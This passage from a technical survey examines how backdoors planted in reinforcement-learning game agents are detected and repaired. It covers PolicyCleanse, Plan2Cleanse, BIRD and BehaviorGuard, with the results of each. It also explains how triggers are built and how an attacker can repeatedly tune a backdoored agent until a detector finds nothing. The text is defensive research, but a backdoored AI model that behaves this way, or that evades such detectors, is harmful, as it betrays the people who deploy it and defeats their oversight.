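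The input has to be longer than the signature. A recurrent policy could in principle read a signature that the opponent encodes in its moves over many steps. But four moves, each chosen from six actions, carry only log₂ 1,296 ≈ 10 bits, and an opponent who moves at random produces any given sequence about once in 1,296 tries. A 256-bit signature would take about 100 moves, and the policy would have to read and remember each one without error. The triggers in the published experiments are all far shorter than that, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

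Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a user who can read every weight. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, spectral methods provably fail against these backdoors. The proofs cover classifiers built on random features and networks with one hidden layer, trained on labelled examples. They don't cover recurrent networks or policies trained on rewards, so no theorem supports BLAST's success against spectral signatures, which was measured on one policy.

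One of their weaker definitions, which does carry over, calls a backdoor undetectable to a set of statistics if it changes none of their averages by more than ε. Suppose a backdoored policy acts differently from a clean one in a share δ of situations. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation and the action then changes by at most δ, whatever network the policy uses. For example, a policy that differs in 0.5% of situations can't shift the frequency of any action by more than half a percentage point. The bound holds for a fixed set of situations. In a real game the difference can grow, because one different move changes the situations that follow.

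Because the attacker uses ordinary training, they can only implant triggers that a defender could also learn to recognise. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, worked out this limit for models that learn a backdoor from labelled examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises it too.

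Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers below 1,024. Under one rule, the trigger was a number of at least 512 at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The other rule added all 16 numbers using secret weights, divided the sum by 1,024 and compared the remainder with 512. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

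The theorem fits BACKDOORL reasonably well if we treat each recorded game as one example. It doesn't strictly apply to SCAB or BLAST, because their victims influence the data they learn from, but the underlying idea probably holds for them too.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't provide them, and that an attacker can make them scarce. In another test, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text, and the defender had to find likely triggers by searching the backdoored model. This worked for up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 samples. BLAST's five-step trigger also combines ten conditions, two coordinates at each step, but the comparison is loose because game positions are not strings. For game policies, *Plan2Cleanse* does the corresponding search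 over an opponent's moves, looking for sequences that make the suspect policy lose.

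## Testing a policy by searching for the behaviour that sets it off

Recorded games help a defender only if the attacker has already shown the trigger in them. A defender with a simulator can instead have a second agent try many movements against the suspect policy, looking for one after which the suspect's performance collapses. The defender can detect this from the suspect's reward, so they don't need to know what the trigger looks like.

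The number of possible movements is enormous. A humanoid controls 17 joints, so a ten-step movement consists of 170 numbers, and a 40-step movement by an ant with eight joints consists of 320. But the search doesn't have to reproduce the trigger exactly, because a network that has learned to recognise one movement often responds to similar ones.

### An opponent trained on the reversed reward

Guo and colleagues built the first search of this kind, PolicyCleanse, and presented it at the ICCV conference in 2023. The defender needs a simulator and the suspect's rewards, but can search without reading the suspect's weights. As in the search for adversarial policies, the defender freezes the suspect and trains an opponent against it with PPO. Each practice match has two phases:

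1. **Performing.** The opponent moves for N steps and earns the suspect's reward with the sign reversed. N is 10 for humanoids and 40 for ants.
2. **Observing.** The opponent stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's reward.

The opponent learns to maximise

Σₜ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ −γᵗ R(t) + γᴺ B

where R(t) is the suspect's reward at step t. B is a large bonus if the suspect collapses in the second phase and an equally large penalty if it doesn't. The second phase allows for the delay between trigger and misbehaviour, and detection improved as it grew longer, up to 50 steps.

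For humanoids, a collapse is simply a fall. For ants, Guo and colleagues measured the suspect's losses in 500 matches against a motionless opponent and set the threshold at

median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a match's loss from the median loss. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so the rule flags losses about four standard deviations worse than usual.

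Whether a search finds a trigger also depends on the starting positions, so the defender repeats the search from many random starts and treats the policy as backdoored if any search succeeds. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each game, with 500 random starts. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of the searches against backdoored ants and 36.6% of those against backdoored humanoids found a trigger. No search against a clean agent found one, so this rule classified every agent correctly.

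They also report that three random starts are enough to find every backdoor, and that one start finds about 80% of them in three of the four games. These figures are consistent, since three searches that each succeed 80% of the time all fail in 0.8% of cases. But at a success rate of 11.6%, three searches would find a backdoor 31% of the time, and a defender would need 38 searches to reach 99%. The low rates probably come from the weaker backdoors in the test, which make the victim stand still or act at random instead of failing quickly.

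The search usually found a first trigger in fewer than 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours on a single graphics card. A full run of 2,500 iterations took about six hours.

An attacker who has the detector can evade it. Guo and colleagues ran PolicyCleanse on a backdoored agent, made it fail more slowly, and repeated this until 5,000 iterations of searching found nothing, which took 10 to 13 rounds. This produced the slow-losing victims described earlier, whose backdoors worked less well. A defender could observe the agent for longer than 50 steps, but an attacker who knew the new length could repeat the procedure.

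### Retraining on normal games

The simplest repair is to keep training the suspect policy on normal games in the hope of removing the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried this on BACKDOORL, and Yu and colleagues did something similar with PPO when they tested BehaviorGuard. The table shows the victim's win rate when the opponent shows the trigger, before and after retraining.

| Contest | Wang and colleagues, before | Wang and colleagues, after | Yu and colleagues, before | Yu and colleagues, after |
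|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 23.8% | 39.0% | 18.8% | 37.4% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 9.9% | 5.0% | not tested | not tested |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 18.3% | 27.7% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 10.9% | 22.5% | 15.9% | 27.8% |

The two sets of results agree closely. Retraining recovered about 60% of the win rate lost to the trigger in the ant race, 20% to 30% in You Shall Not Pass and nearly 70% in Sumo, but it made the result worse in the humanoid race. In Yu and colleagues' test, retraining also lowered the win rate in normal games, from 48.7% to 37.3% in You Shall Not Pass and from 33.0% to 27.2% in Sumo.

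Liu and colleagues found SCAB even harder to remove. After 128,000 steps of further training, the trigger success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

Normal games contain no trigger, so training on them never penalises the victim's bad response to it. Such training can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, when its updates happen to change the weights that encode it. A defender who has found a trigger can train the victim directly on the situations where it responds badly.

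Guo and colleagues repair the suspect using matches in which a found trigger made it fail. At each step, they search for the action that would have earned the most reward from the same position and substitute it for the suspect's. They then retrain the suspect by behavioural cloning on a mixture of these corrected matches and normal ones. With the same number of samples, this raised the win rate at least 3% above Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning. About 1,500 found triggers were enough in the humanoid games, while the repaired ant got worse with more than 1,000. The repair took about two hours per agent and, unlike the search, requires access to the weights.

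### Planning the opponent's moves

*Plan2Cleanse*, published in May 2026, replaces the trained opponent with a planner. The defender can query the suspect and run a simulator, but needs no weights, training data or clean games. The setting is again a two-player Markov game. The planner looks for a sequence of opponent moves a₁, …, a_T that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (−R(sₜ, bₜ, aₜ)) ]

where bₜ is the suspect's own action in state sₜ and R is its reward. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible move sequences and spends most of its effort on promising branches. Each round has four steps:

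1. Follow the tree from the starting state to a point where it ends.
2. Add a new opponent move there. With a set probability, choose it at random from all possible moves. Otherwise choose it from the region around the best move so far, meaning all the moves that lie closer to that one than to any other move already tried at that point.
3. Simulate the suspect's reply and the rest of the sequence, and add up the reward that the suspect loses.
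4. Pass the result back up the tree, giving each move the value of its best continuation.

The regions in step 2 are called Voronoi cells. They shrink as the tree grows, so the search gradually concentrates on a small set of movements.

Step 4 uses the maximum result of a branch, rather than the average that tree searches often use, because an average can hide a rare trigger. Suppose that one continuation in a hundred sets off the backdoor and makes the suspect lose 100 points, while the others have no effect on its score. The branch has an average value of 1 but a maximum of 100. A single lucky result can inflate the maximum, so the defender replays each candidate to confirm that it works reliably.

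The paper's formal model includes the trigger's status in the game's state. A real victim keeps that status in its recurrent memory, so a defender who returns the simulator to an earlier point must also restore that memory. If the suspect policy is a black box, the defender may have to replay the match from the start.

The rule for raising an alarm depends on the environment:

- **Humanoids:** the suspect falls, which the simulator registers as a sudden drop in its centre of mass.
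- **Ants:** the suspect's loss exceeds the same threshold as in PolicyCleanse, except that the 500 reference matches use an opponent that moves at random.
- **Wireless network:** a malicious device cuts off another device that had a stable signal. In this simulated network the suspect is the controller of a base station, and the trigger is a sequence of signals from the malicious device.

The developers used BACKDOORL's method to build ten backdoored policies for each environment. They ran each search from 500 random starts, with up to 1,000 episodes per start. The table gives the share of starts from which a search found at least one trigger.

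| Environment | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless network, backdoor responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless network, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The planner's advantage is largest where few movements trigger the backdoor. The ant race is a poor test of any search because random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse there. With 1,000 tries per start, random moves reach 58.6% if only about one movement in 1,100 sets off the alarm.

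The planner also used fewer simulation steps per trigger found, 46 compared with 765 for humanoids and 384 compared with 1,296 for ants. It is hard to believe that the planner found its first humanoid trigger in 46 steps, fewer than five ten-step movements, when 1,000 random attempts usually find nothing. The figure is probably an average that includes many triggers found close together after the first.

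The search worked almost as well when the suspect policy's only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With random noise added to the rewards, the search raised no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. The paper recommends repeating the search from several starts because it can miss rare triggers.

All the behavioural backdoors in these tests cause a lasting collapse. But SCAB's implanted response is only four no-ops, which may make a Pong player lose one point or none, so an alarm rule based on falls or extreme losses could easily miss it.

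### Replanning during the match

Plan2Cleanse corrects the suspect policy's play without changing its weights. During a match, the defender checks whether each opponent move falls in a region where the search found triggers. If it does, a planner simulates 500 short continuations from the current position. The planner tries small random changes to the suspect policy's own action and plays the action with the best result.

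In the humanoid race, replanning raised the triggered win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. PolicyCleanse reached 39.7%, and a clean policy won 47.0% of races against the same opponent. Repair alone should not make a policy win more often than a clean one, so part of the gain probably comes from the planner, which can look ahead in a simulator while the clean policy can't. Giving the clean policy the same planner would show how much. For ants, replanning reached 31.3%, below PolicyCleanse's 40.3%.

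Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps, and the simulator has to keep up with the real match. The wireless controller needs a much smaller search, which took 26 milliseconds on average, fast enough for this kind of network, where a controller has between 10 milliseconds and one second to respond.

### BIRD and the teams attacked by BLAST

Both searches assume a two-player contest. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) proposed a more general method that works in a clean environment and needs no knowledge of the attack or the training process. It treats recovering the trigger as an optimisation problem, searching over changes to the policy's input rather than another agent's moves. It looks for a change that makes the reward fall, called a pseudo-trigger, and then uses it to fine-tune the policy.

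Fang and colleagues tested BIRD on BLAST, their own attack. They ran each backdoored team with and without the pseudo-trigger. They set the alarm threshold at the largest consecutive fall in reward without the pseudo-trigger, plus its standard deviation. BIRD detected the backdoor in two of the nine combinations of map and algorithm, VDN on 3m and MAPPO on 2s3z.

They attribute the seven failures to BLAST's delay, since the reward does not fall while the pseudo-trigger is present. The alarm rule may also be a reason. In StarCraft, the reward jumps when an enemy dies and drops back at the next step, so normal battles already contain large falls. A backdoored team that stops doing damage earns a steadily low reward, which need not fall more sharply than usual at any step.

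The two successes could be false alarms, because Fang and colleagues report no runs of BIRD on clean teams. People who design an attack also have less reason to tune a defence well, so an independent test might give BIRD a better result.

BIRD did much better in a later test of repairs by Yu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BLAST. It recovered 82% of the performance lost to a cooperative attack with a similar trigger made of positions and moves. A good repair does not imply good detection, because fine-tuning may help even when the pseudo-trigger is wrong.

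### Watching for drift during play

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues presented at IJCAI in 2026, works during play and does not search at all. The defender needs the policy's action probabilities and a record of clean games. At each step, the detector computes the drift score described earlier. For matches between several agents, it summarises the scores in three numbers:

- the mean drift over the match,
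- the share of steps with a rare drift value, where "rare" means less likely than all but 5% of the values in clean games,
- the density change rate, which is the average change from one step to the next in how common the current drift value is.

It expresses each as a distance from its clean average in standard deviations (z) and combines them with weights:

score = w₁ z_mean + w₂ z_rare + w₃ z_change

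The detector raises an alarm if the score is higher than in 95% of clean matches, so about one clean match in twenty causes a false alarm. With a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of clean matches, it caught 92% of triggered matches in You Shall Not Pass, 88% in Sumo and 90% in the ant race. Even at this threshold, about half of all alarms will be false if the attacker shows the trigger in one match out of 100.

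Without the density change rate, the detector caught only 45% to 52%. The rate probably matters because a BACKDOORL victim's drift is unusually concentrated in Sumo. This concentration lowers the share of rare values, which would make the victim look more normal, but it also makes the distribution steeper, so small movements in drift change the density more.

To limit the damage, the guard acts only after five consecutive steps with drift above the 95th percentile of clean steps. Then, with probability 0.5, it replaces the policy's action with the most typical clean action for that time step. It corrects only the victim in competitive games but can correct every team member in cooperative ones. If steps were independent, a clean policy would set off the guard at about three steps in ten million. Drift at neighbouring steps is probably correlated, which would make the true rate higher.

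The table gives win rates over 1,000 games. The contests use BACKDOORL, and the team games use MARNet. COMA is a cooperative algorithm that, like MAPPO, uses a central value function during training.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BIRD | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 36.6% |
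| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 18.8% | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 93.6% | 94.2% |

The guard hardly changed the results of games without a trigger. In tests on single-agent Atari games, it took 19 minutes to calibrate and added 18% to the running time.

For teams, the relevant evidence on behavioural triggers is a test with a trigger similar to BLAST's, in which BehaviorGuard recovered 95% of the lost performance. Yu and colleagues report only this ratio, without win rates. The team results in the table don't test behavioural triggers, because the MARNet trigger was a visual texture.

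The results for the robot contests are surprisingly good. The replacement action depends only on the time step and ignores where the two bodies are, so a humanoid that receives half its joint commands this way might be expected to fall over. The drift score also requires a probability for each action in a finite set, but these robots choose continuous joint commands. The paper doesn't explain how it converts one into the other, and it lists the extension to continuous actions as future work. Until another team reproduces these results from the published code, they are weaker evidence than they appear.

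### A planted backdoor or an ordinary weakness

A search that rewards an opponent when the suspect policy fails is nearly the same as the search used to find adversarial policies, which beat policies that nobody has tampered with. So a successful search does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

PolicyCleanse distinguishes backdoors from ordinary weaknesses to adversarial opponents partly through its second phase. Its opponent moves briefly and then stands still, whereas the fallen opponent in Gleave and colleagues' work stays in the victim's view for the whole match. A suspect agent that collapses after the opponent stops is responding to something that has already ended, which is typical of a backdoor. The main evidence that this works is that no search succeeded against a clean agent. With only 50 clean agents per game, however, the false alarm rate could still be up to about 6%.

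The comparison is flawed in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, though, because the clean agents had no memory, while the backdoored ones were LSTMs. An agent without memory can't react to a movement that is over, unless the movement has physically disturbed it, so the clean agents might have passed because of their architecture. A better control would be an LSTM trained by cloning on clean games only. In Sumo, both the clean and backdoored agents were LSTMs, but the backdoored humanoids were the oversensitive ones described earlier. A search that makes them fall has found a weakness that the attack created, though not necessarily the trigger that the attacker chose.

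Plan2Cleanse has no separate test for an individual alarm. It defines a valid trigger as a sequence that leads to a low return, and an ordinary weakness also fits this definition. It reports that the search found nothing in clean models in any environment, but doesn't state how many it tried. It also compares 100 found sequences with the true trigger in each environment. For humanoids, the average distance from the true trigger was 2.51 for found sequences and 3.70 for normal movements. For ants, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. The search moves towards the planted trigger without reproducing it. This supports the method in general, but a defender can't make the same comparison without knowing the true trigger.

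BehaviorGuard has a similar difficulty, because a policy without a backdoor may also take unusual actions against an opponent with an unfamiliar style. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents may require a new calibration. BIRD's alarm, as Fang and colleagues applied it, measures only how far the reward falls, so it can't identify the cause.

A defender who has no cleanly trained policy can replay the movement the search found against policies from unrelated suppliers. If it defeats most of them, the weakness probably comes from the game or the usual training method. If it defeats only the suspect, a backdoor becomes more likely but not certain, since some adversarial policies also work against only one victim. The defender should repair the policy in either case, but the result helps them decide whether to trust the supplier's other policies and whether to keep searching this one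 for a second trigger.
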